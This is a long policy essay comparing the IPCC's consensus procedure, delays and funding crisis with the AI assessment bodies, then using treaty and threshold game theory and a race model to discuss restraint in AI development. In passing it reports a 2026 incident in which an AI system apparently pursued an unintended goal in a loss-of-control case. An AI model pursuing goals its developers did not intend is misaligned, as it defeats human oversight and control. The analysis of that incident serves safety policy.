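IPCC authors grade their findings in fixed terms. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where authors can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. The scale lets readers compare one assessment with the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It judged human influence very likely to be the main cause in 2007 and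 extremely likely (at least 95 per cent) in 2013, and by 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. But in experiments that the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, ordinary readers took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Any AI panel that borrows the scale should print the numbers beside the words.

Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, and no line passes until every delegation present accepts it. The authors can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters, so governments can rarely add a falsehood to the summary, but they can remove material. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's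 text on that chapter because each passage made some government uncomfortable. The material stayed in the chapter, since governments accept the full report without negotiating its wording, but far fewer people read the chapters.

### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

A smaller and quicker body already existed. In 1986 two UN agencies and an international council of scientists had set up an advisory group on greenhouse gases, a handful of experts who answered to no government. According to Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the IPCC's origins, the group's independence made American officials uneasy. Some of those officials wanted a climate treaty and others wanted more research. A panel of governments suited both camps because it let them take the problem seriously without committing anyone to a treaty, and it kept officials in control of the subject.

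Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chairman, gave another reason, arguing that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal quotes a former IPCC vice-chairman who credits the panel's creation to an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the new panel to assess the size, timing and effects of climate change and "realistic response strategies", according to another *Q&A* (Keating, 2026).

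Governments gained control over the summary in exchange for most of their freedom to dispute it. A minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence in a negotiation as the opinion of foreign activists if the minister's own delegation approved it. Governments adopted the UNFCCC two years after the IPCC's first assessment, and Keating notes that analysts credit the fifth assessment with informing the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. But approval does not prevent every dispute. At the 2018 COP, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming that governments had approved two months earlier.

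The drawback is that such a body works slowly. The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the interval has grown from five years to nine. The pandemic accounts for part of the last interval. These gaps were tolerable for climate change, where the central estimate of climate sensitivity barely moved in four decades, but a nine-year-old assessment of AI would describe a different technology.

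### Whether the procedure makes scientists too cautious

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier climate projections with later observations in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* They found that climate scientists had underestimated several important changes, including sea level rise and the loss of Arctic ice, although critics on the right have long accused them of exaggerating. The paper attributes the underestimates to professional habit. Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one, and public attacks on "alarmists" lead them to demand even more.

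Their clearest example is the IPCC's fourth assessment, which projected in 2007 that the sea would rise by 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC had no models it trusted to predict it. The report disclosed the omission, but many readers still took 59 centimetres for the worst case. In 2013, with better ice models, the IPCC's projections reached 82 centimetres.

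The evidence on the other side is substantial. Hausfather and colleagues showed that most climate models predicted temperature well and did not generally underestimate warming. In its first assessment, the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions grew unchecked, and the world has warmed by roughly 0.2°C a decade. In 2007 the IPCC overstated the danger to Himalayan glaciers, claiming that they could vanish by 2035, and it withdrew the claim in 2010. Even on sea level, the record is mixed. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues reported in 2025 that the IPCC's projection from the mid-1990s came within about a centimetre of the rise observed over the next three decades. But the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about two centimetres, so its accuracy was partly luck.

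Brysse's thesis holds up only in a narrower form than its title suggests. The IPCC has been accurate where the physics is well understood, but has tended to say too little about processes that could be large but that nobody can yet model. A panel that must agree on every number will be tempted to leave such a process out, and the omission makes it look to readers as if the process has no effect. For AI this is the more worrying kind of caution, because nobody can model almost everything that people fear from advanced systems. An AI panel would need to describe in its reports the dangers it cannot quantify, and state plainly that the range it gives excludes them.

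### Six meetings without a timetable

Governments began the seventh assessment in July 2023 and have still not agreed when to publish it. They failed to reach agreement in Istanbul in January 2024, then in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok, and for the sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. Meanwhile, authors have been drafting the volumes.

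The quarrel is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. It is meant to shape the next round of national targets. Its technical phase ends in June 2028, and it concludes at COP33 late that year. IPCC assessments take longer than five years, so the two schedules don't stay aligned. The IPCC anticipated the mismatch as early as 2017 and set up a task group, which considered shorter assessments, longer ones with interim updates, and special reports for each stocktake. The group ended in deadlock, as Bomzan (2026) recounts in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

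In Addis Ababa delegates narrowed seven proposals to four before time ran out.

| Proposal | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

Everyone accepts that the physical science volume can come out in the spring of 2028. The dispute is over when to publish the other two volumes, which bear most directly on what governments should do. Even the fastest schedule would deliver them after the technical phase has closed, in time only for the political talks at the end. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April 2028, but that option was not among the final four.

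Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, as Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Saudi Arabia argues that a compressed schedule would make reviews overlap and shut out governments with few staff, and it objects to a plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". India says the IPCC exists to inform the world about warming in general, not to serve one review process. Russia thinks the literature is unlikely to become outdated if the volumes come later.

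The complaint about workload has merit. Before an online session in December, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said afterwards that fewer than ten had managed to take part. But workload cannot explain the split, because the least developed countries and the small islands want the faster schedule despite having some of the smallest delegations. Saudi Arabia and Russia may also object because they are large oil exporters, and a stocktake without a new assessment of emission cuts would put less pressure on them. This motive is inferred from their interests, and it fits India and Kenya less well.

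Consensus lets a small group hold everything up, whatever its motives. In Bangkok in March 2026, governments spent much of the first day arguing about whether the timetable should be on the agenda. They could not approve the minutes of their three previous sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to identify who had said what, while Saudi Arabia opposed any count of how many countries had taken each side. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India argued that the number of countries on each side does not matter because the panel works by consensus. India was right under the rules, and this is why a few countries can block a decision that most support.

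### The budget and the American withdrawal

The dispute then spread to the budget, as some countries objected to proposals whose spending plans implied one timetable or another. The failure in Addis Ababa therefore left the IPCC with no budget for 2027. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without a budget the secretariat may not use even the money it already has. IPCC scientists warned of the funding crunch in an open letter, which Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

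Governments agreed on a partial IPCC budget for 2027 early on 4 December 2026, after three days of online talks, and put off talks on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC's press release said that all planned work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called this "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session quotes Jim Skea, the IPCC's chairman, describing the budget as a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice".

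The IPCC was already spending more than it received, and its largest donor, the United States, gave nothing in 2025. The United States has provided about $67 million, or roughly 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. Other countries filled the gap when President Trump cut US funding in 2017, but by October 2025 total contributions were in what the IPCC called an "accelerating decline".

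On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, the UNFCCC and 64 other bodies, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Any UN member may take part in the IPCC, and there is no formal way to leave, so the United States has simply stopped participating. It had already missed a plenary session for the first time in March 2025, and NASA ended its contract to support the working group on cutting emissions. A country can leave the UNFCCC one year after giving notice. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and, as of that November, was due to leave the UNFCCC in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

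American scientists are still taking part. Universities and other channels nominate them now that the government does not, and 55 of the current assessment's authors work at American institutions. Philanthropists fund travel for some of them. The science should therefore suffer less than the politics. An absent government has no say over the summary, which may make it easier to finish. But that government also has no reason to feel bound by the result, and governments were asked to approve the text so that they would be bound by it.

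### Two assessment bodies for AI

AI already has two bodies that resemble the IPCC, and neither lets governments approve the text. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. It is led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI. The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers who commented on the drafts, but the writers decided what to include.

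Even a yearly report proved too slow. Writing for the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it was published eight weeks later, OpenAI announced results from o3, a new model that was much better at mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio wrote in a note at the front that the risks might need reassessing. Later in 2025 his team began issuing short updates between editions.

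The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members come from all regions and serve as individuals, not as delegates. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. UN staff support the work but do not direct it, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026).

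The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report covers seven domains, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, dealt with the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier.

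| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Science, effects and responses to climate change | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | About 100 experts under one chair | 40 appointed experts |
| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The panel |
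| Speed | Five to nine years | About a year, with updates | A year, with briefs in about two months |
| Advice on policy | Sets out options, recommends none | None | Relevant to policy, recommends none |

The panel's independence has affected its tone as well as its speed. Its brief examines three conditions that researchers had long expected to produce a loss of control: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said that all three had come together in a real system in the summer of 2026. The press release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A body of 195 delegations would be very unlikely to agree to that sentence, or to anything in the 26 days the panel took after OpenAI and two research firms published their investigations.

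No government has accepted the sentence either. A negotiator who dislikes it can say that 40 individuals wrote it. The United States, where most of the leading companies are, voted against the panel's appointment and, according to *TIME*, also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report. So the AI bodies are faster than the IPCC but lack its standing.

### When the evidence comes too late

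The UN panel's preliminary report describes a difficulty that affects any assessment body. Policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, it could be too late to prevent the harm. The first International AI Safety Report had called this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but governments that wait for proof may be unprepared if a capability appears suddenly.

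Suppose the first clear signs of a dangerous AI ability appear a year before it causes a catastrophe, which is the upper end of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei fears. The IPCC will need 32 or 33 months, under the schedules now being discussed, to go from choosing its authors to publishing its first volume. An assessment that slow would appear almost two years after the catastrophe. A panel that took two months would leave governments ten months to respond, or four if the signs appeared only six months ahead. Democratic legislatures seldom pass a complicated law even in ten months unless somebody has already drafted it. Faster science therefore helps only if governments decide in advance how they will respond to its findings.

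Panels can also report on the causes of a harm before the harm can be observed. The climate scientists of 1979 could not yet see warming, so they examined the mechanism that would cause it. The UN panel's three conditions allow a similar approach to AI, because researchers can look for each one separately, and in weaker systems, before they combine to do serious harm. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that people would remain in control. Officials in 1980 made the mistake of treating uncertainty about the climate as evidence of safety.

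The argument that clear evidence will come too late can justify almost any restriction. If that is always true, a lack of evidence can never count against a fear. A panel can guard against this by stating in each yearly report what it expects researchers to observe over the next year if a danger is growing, then reporting whether they observed it. If it used the IPCC's graded terms, readers could see whether its confidence in a danger had fallen since the previous year.

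### Objections to an IPCC for AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any "IPCC for AI". A sceptic of regulation has at least two good reasons to agree. An official panel tends to produce an official consensus, but AI researchers have not reached one. Climate scientists had studied the greenhouse effect for a century when the IPCC was founded in 1988, whereas AI experts still disagree about whether current methods could produce an uncontrollable system. An official report could make that dispute look settled, and regulators would then cite the report.

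The other reason is the choice of people. Bengio leads both bodies, and in 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. His scientific standing is beyond question, and believing a danger is real doesn't disqualify him from studying it. But the White House trusted Charney's panel partly because most of its members had taken no earlier position on carbon dioxide. Agreement between two assessments is also weaker evidence when the same person leads both. Appointing a different chair for one of them would have little downside.

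These are reasons to design a panel carefully and print disagreement in full, but they don't justify having no panel. Governments will make decisions about AI anyway, and without a panel they will rely on the companies, experts they happen to know, or national advisory committees that the next administration can dissolve.

Defining AI is another problem. The term covers a tool that reads X-rays, a chatbot, a system that ranks job applicants and a team of agents that can hack into a company, so a finding about one may not apply to the others. The IPCC never had this problem, because a molecule of carbon dioxide behaves the same way whatever released it. The panel covers seven domains, so it will also have to decide how much of its 40 members' time to spend on the frontier models that pacing concerns. Its mandate excludes military AI, although fear of a rival's military strength is one of the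 main reasons governments refuse to slow down.

The most serious objection is that an assessment body can review only what it can see. A few companies hold much of the important evidence about AI, including unreleased models, records of misbehaviour, and tests they can choose not to publish. OpenAI let in outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, but the UN panel has no power to make a company do this. Such a panel will know most about the most open companies, and may make them look the most dangerous.

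Governments could reduce the problem by requiring frontier companies to report serious incidents and internal test results to the panel in confidence. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies could also tell the panel what they find, if their contracts allow it. Either arrangement would improve the panel's findings more than any change to its procedure.

### Which features to copy

Governments that set up such a body must choose between approving its reports themselves and leaving them to independent scientists. Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues considered this choice in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They doubted that any single institution could be scientifically rigorous, fast and politically legitimate at once, so they favoured parallel efforts in which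 the UN would provide a broad and inclusive assessment and independent scientists would study the risks of advanced AI in more depth.

That is roughly what now exists, but neither effort includes a step where governments commit to the findings. They could add one without giving anyone a veto over publication. The panel would publish on its own authority, and governments would meet some weeks later to decide which of its main findings they accept. A government that refused would have to do so publicly and by name, and its refusal would delay nothing. This acceptance would carry less weight than the IPCC's, since governments would not have worked through every line. But American and Chinese agreement matters most for pacing, and a short list of findings that both governments accept would be worth more than a long summary approved by every other government.

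There is also a trade-off between breadth and speed. A broad report gives every country a reason to care, including the many that have no frontier AI company and worry more about jobs, languages or schools, but a narrow report can be published before its findings go out of date. The UN panel sensibly combines a broad annual report with quick briefs on single events, and the briefs are the part needed for pacing AI. The IPCC similarly supplements its broad assessments with special reports, such as the one on 1.5°C, but these still take years.

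Both AI bodies have copied the IPCC's rule of informing policy decisions without recommending any. The rule protects scientists from accusations of playing politics, but still allows them to say what a goal would require. The IPCC can say that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050, while leaving governments to decide whether to pursue that limit. An AI panel could give similar conditional answers, such as what researchers would probably learn about a model's faults if its successor came a year later. It cannot yet do so nearly as precisely as the IPCC, because it lacks a theory and a unit of measurement. The Montreal Protocol's technical panels went further and told governments which substitutes were ready for use.

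The designers of a new panel on antimicrobial resistance, the process by which germs stop responding to drugs, had the same models to choose from. In 2024 UN members called for an "independent panel for evidence for action", a name that stresses independence and ties the science to decisions. The designers also face a gap in the data. Almost half the world's countries reported no resistance figures to the World Health Organization's monitoring system in 2023, so a panel that only reviewed published studies would lack data on many of the places where resistance is worst. Those countries often lack the laboratories to measure it. AI companies already have measurements of their own systems, so the gap in AI data is easier to close by law.

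The IPCC's members must agree on a new timetable for each assessment and on a budget. They recently linked the two, and a dispute about one then blocked both. IPCC governments will try again to agree on publication dates in Singapore in March 2027. A body that assesses AI can avoid this problem if its founding resolution fixes its publication dates and guarantees several years of funding. The UN AI Panel at least has set deadlines, because its annual report has to be ready for a yearly UN conference on AI governance, next due in New York in May 2027.

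## Bringing in rivals who gain by staying out

A government can accept everything a scientific panel reports and still prefer that other governments act on it. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while the benefit spreads across the world, so each country does best if the others cut and it does not. For more than thirty years, this temptation to free-ride has been economists' standard explanation for weak climate treaties. The temptation could be stronger in AI, because a country that keeps developing it while others hold back might also win the race.

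### Why treaties stay small

No court can force a country to join a treaty or remain in one, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett asked how many countries would take part purely out of self-interest. He called an agreement stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The arithmetic is easiest in the simplified version in his *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

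In an example with ten identical countries, a country that holds back gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. Holding back therefore leaves it 2.5 worse off whatever the others do, so without a treaty no country does it. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, for a total of 65.

Now suppose the countries that sign a treaty decide together whether to hold back. Three signatories would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would not hold back. Four would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they would. None of the four wants to leave, because the remaining three would then stop holding back and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to nothing. No outsider wants to join, because it already gains 4 and would gain only 1.5 as the fifth member. The coalition therefore stays at four members, who gain 0.5 each, while the six outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of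 26.

In this version, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of the cost of restraint to its benefit to each country. In the next table, the cost stays at 3.5 and the benefit varies.

| Benefit to each country when one holds back | Countries that sign | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
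| 3 | 2 | 53 | 265 |

Barrett's gloomiest conclusion is that countries cooperate least where the world most needs them to. Nearly all of them sign when there is little to gain, and the treaty achieves 90 per cent of the possible benefit, but when there is a great deal to gain only two sign and the treaty achieves 20 per cent.

In the 1994 model, countries also choose how much to cut, but the result is similar. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published an example with ten equal countries in which only three sign. Their treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but it would be 200,000 if all ten cooperated.

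Countries that deal with each other year after year can threaten to punish a free-rider later, but Barrett argues that they would have to be willing to carry out the threat. The threat becomes less believable as the group grows. If 150 countries resumed polluting because one had defected, they would hurt themselves far more than the defector had hurt them, so they would rather renegotiate.

Barrett also concludes that getting countries to join is harder than making members comply. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as though it had left, so a penalty that stops members from leaving will also stop them from cheating.

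Barrett's model assumes that all countries are alike, which real ones are not. Finus and McGinty (2015) let costs and benefits differ between countries and found that these differences can help an agreement succeed, which reverses some of Barrett's pessimism. Even in Barrett's model, the prospects are much better when few countries are involved. If only two countries matter and both gain from joint restraint, both sign, because each knows that if it leaves, the other will abandon restraint too.

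### Cooperation in the laboratory

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that used real money to test whether the fear of a shared disaster can overcome free-riding. They divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group collected €120, or €20 per student, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it.

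When the risk of losing the money was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, one of ten did, and at 10 per cent none did. Failure at the lowest risk was reasonable, since students who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, compared with €20 if everyone paid a fair share. At the highest risk, students who paid nothing would keep only €4 on average, yet half the groups failed.

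Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, then varied what the players knew about the danger. They put 400 students into groups of ten, and each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a much larger sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

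When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Knowing the size of the loss, rather than only that it would be between €10 and €20, made no significant difference. When the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss. These groups proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80.

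The difference comes from how much an additional expensive chip is worth to the player who buys it. If the group needs 150 chips and is about to reach that number, a player who holds back one chip saves less than €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents it pays back. A selfish player won't spend €1 to get 20 cents, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

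The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty cooperation can survive:

widest tolerable range = loss ÷ (price of a chip − what it pays its buyer) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested that prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
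|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a second confirmation.

In reality, scientists would narrow the range while countries were already acting. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a test of this in which 240 people played an adapted version of Milinski's ten-round game. Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. The others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the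 range.

The researchers counted how many groups in each version collected at least $120. Nine of ten did when they knew the threshold, three of ten when they received no warning, and four of ten when the warning narrowed the range to $84–156. When the warning narrowed it to $108–132, seven of ten did, although with so few groups the improvement over no warning could be due to chance. Only two of those ten groups paid the $132 needed to be sure of safety.

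Nobody knows where AI's danger threshold lies, or whether there is only one. These experiments suggest that developers who share a fear of catastrophe may sincerely endorse a common goal, promise less than it requires and then do less than they promised. Tests that located the danger very precisely would therefore help governments cooperate as well as inform them, but a modest improvement in precision might change nothing.

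By the same formula, the tolerable range grows with the size of the loss, so players who stood to lose €150 instead of €15 would have had reason to cooperate even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Leaders who expected uncontrolled AI to kill them might likewise hold back without knowing where the danger begins, but unlike the students, they have no experimenter to assure them that the threshold is real.

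Games with small stakes cannot show how governments would behave. The students risked a few tens of euros they had just received, and they decided only for themselves, with no voters or companies to answer to. Most importantly, none of them could win anything by crossing the threshold first. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold weakens cooperation, but their success rates can't be used to estimate the chances of an AI agreement.

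### Clubs that penalise outsiders

If fear of the danger cannot hold an agreement together, countries might do so with a penalty they design themselves. This is the idea behind a club, a group of countries that share a benefit and put non-members at a disadvantage. Military alliances and the world trade system both work this way.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that members of a club of countries adopt a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would apply equally to steel and shoes, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive. He simulated the choices of 15 regions under different carbon prices and tariffs.

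No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 per cent tariff was nearly enough. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. Cutting emissions was so expensive at that price that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and a club with few members could impose only a weak penalty.

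In Nordhaus's example, every rich country except the United States has joined a club with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, because it would escape the other members' tariffs and collect its own from the countries still outside. Almost all of the incentive to join comes from trade, so the club could attract a government that cared little about the climate.

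The model assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate, which is its weakest point. The club's terms are also much harsher for some countries than others. South Africa joined in only 45 per cent of the cases with a tariff and India in 53 per cent. Nordhaus found that countries with carbon-heavy economies, such as South Africa, must either make expensive cuts or lose trade.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) uses a more detailed model that includes global supply chains, and its results support the idea of a club but not every climate tariff. In its model, taxes on the carbon in imports would achieve only 3.4 per cent of the emissions cut that ideal worldwide carbon pricing could. A club that used trade penalties to bring others in would achieve 33 per cent if the European Union started it alone, and 68 per cent if the EU, the United States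 and China started it together.

### Europe's border charge

The closest thing to a test is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Down To Earth's *EU carbon border tax comes into force, raising costs for Indian exporters*. European factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. The mechanism makes importers pay a similar price for the emissions from producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity abroad, minus any carbon price already paid there. It does not apply to a country's other exports, so it is much weaker than Nordhaus's tariff.

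The deduction gives other governments a reason to set a carbon price, since they can then keep revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) finds early signs of this. Timothé Beaufils of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research names Brazil and Turkey as examples in Down To Earth's *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders*. In his team's model, European policy that includes the charge reduces global emissions by 399 million tonnes a year, or by 691 million if major trading partners introduce carbon prices in response.

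That is encouraging, but announcing a carbon price is easier than keeping one high enough to cut emissions. Brazil and Turkey also had other reasons to act, so it is too early to say how much the charge contributed.

Developing countries object that Europe imposed the charge without their agreement and holds them to the same standard as countries that grew rich on fossil fuels. Some of them could profit from selling low-carbon goods to Europe, but only if they can borrow cheaply enough to build the factories, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Eco-Business' *Why developing countries oppose the EU's carbon border tax* reports that China, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa have formally objected at the World Trade Organization. The EU answers that it treats foreign and domestic producers alike and will offer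 money to the countries affected.

E3G's *Safeguarding the EU's CBAM to strengthen global partnerships* describes India as a diplomatic success, because the EU eased tensions there by adding cooperation on carbon pricing to a trade deal. The success may not last. Shortly before COP31 in November 2026, Euronews published *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India*.

The conference failed to agree on its main political declaration. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU's insistence on mentioning the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, a group that often criticises rich countries. By their account, many developing countries would have accepted the declaration even though it did too little about measures such as the border charge, so the charge caused resentment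 but did not make the talks fail.

### Whether free-riding explains climate policy

All these remedies assume that governments do too little because they are free-riding. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger questioned that assumption in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They reviewed policy data, archives and interviews with officials, and found little evidence that fear of free-riders had shaped national decisions. They argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty deals with free-riding, and they attribute weak policy to conflict between domestic winners and losers.

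Kyoto is a good counterexample to Barrett's logic. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, Europe, Japan and others ratified it rather than cutting back or giving up, as his logic implies they should have, and it came into force in 2005.

In a 2023 reply, Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg argued that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested a prediction that does not follow from the theory. A free-rider need not pay attention to what others do. In the ten-country example, a country outside any treaty loses 2.5 by holding back, whether none or all nine of the others hold back too. A government that ignores its neighbours' policies may therefore be free-riding just as the theory describes.

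The reply is right about countries that act alone. It is less convincing about treaty members, whose restraint is supposed to depend on what other members do. The reply also makes the theory hard to test, since a government that does little because of free-riding looks much like one that does little because its coal industry is powerful. Aklin and Mildenberger had themselves pointed out that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. Both are probably partly right, and the dispute matters mainly because a penalty on outsiders will achieve little where domestic opposition is the real obstacle.

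The evidence that rivalry matters is more direct in AI. The signers of the July letter and President Trump both gave competition as a reason not to slow down alone. But such statements can also be excuses. A company that would oppose regulation anyway has an incentive to cite competition with China, and it would still oppose it after an international agreement.

### A race that the winner can lose

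In climate policy, a free-rider's own emissions do it little or no harm because they are such a small part of the total. But a developer who builds an uncontrollable AI may be its first victim. Whether this weakens the motive to defect depends on how likely the developer thinks that outcome is.

Suppose two developers are in a race. Winning is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4, but both get nothing if there is a catastrophe. If both are careful, or both rush, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins. A careful winner causes no catastrophe, while a winner that rushed causes one with probability p.

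If both developers are careful, each can expect 7. One that rushes while its rival is careful can expect 10 × (1 − p), where p is the risk from rushing, so it gains by rushing only if p is below 30 per cent. But if the rival is already rushing, a careful developer can expect only 4 × (1 − p), while one that also rushes can expect 7 × (1 − p). Rushing is then better however high the risk, assuming that a second rusher does not add to it.

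The race therefore becomes a problem of trust once the risk of catastrophe from unsafe AI is high enough. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will rush if it expects the other to. The threshold depends on how bad it is to lose. If coming second were worth 8, the risk would have to exceed only 10 per cent. If a catastrophe were worth -100 instead of zero, with second place still worth 4, the threshold would be about 3 per cent.

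Each government acts on how large it believes the risk to be. If one thinks the danger is negligible, it will rush, and a more worried rival that knows this has a reason to rush too. The more optimistic side can therefore set the pace for both. Shared evidence such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is valuable because it could bring the two sides' estimates closer together.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a fuller model in which several teams of differing ability each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to take risks. Public rankings of AI models may therefore make the race more dangerous, while information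 about a rival's precautions could make it safer.

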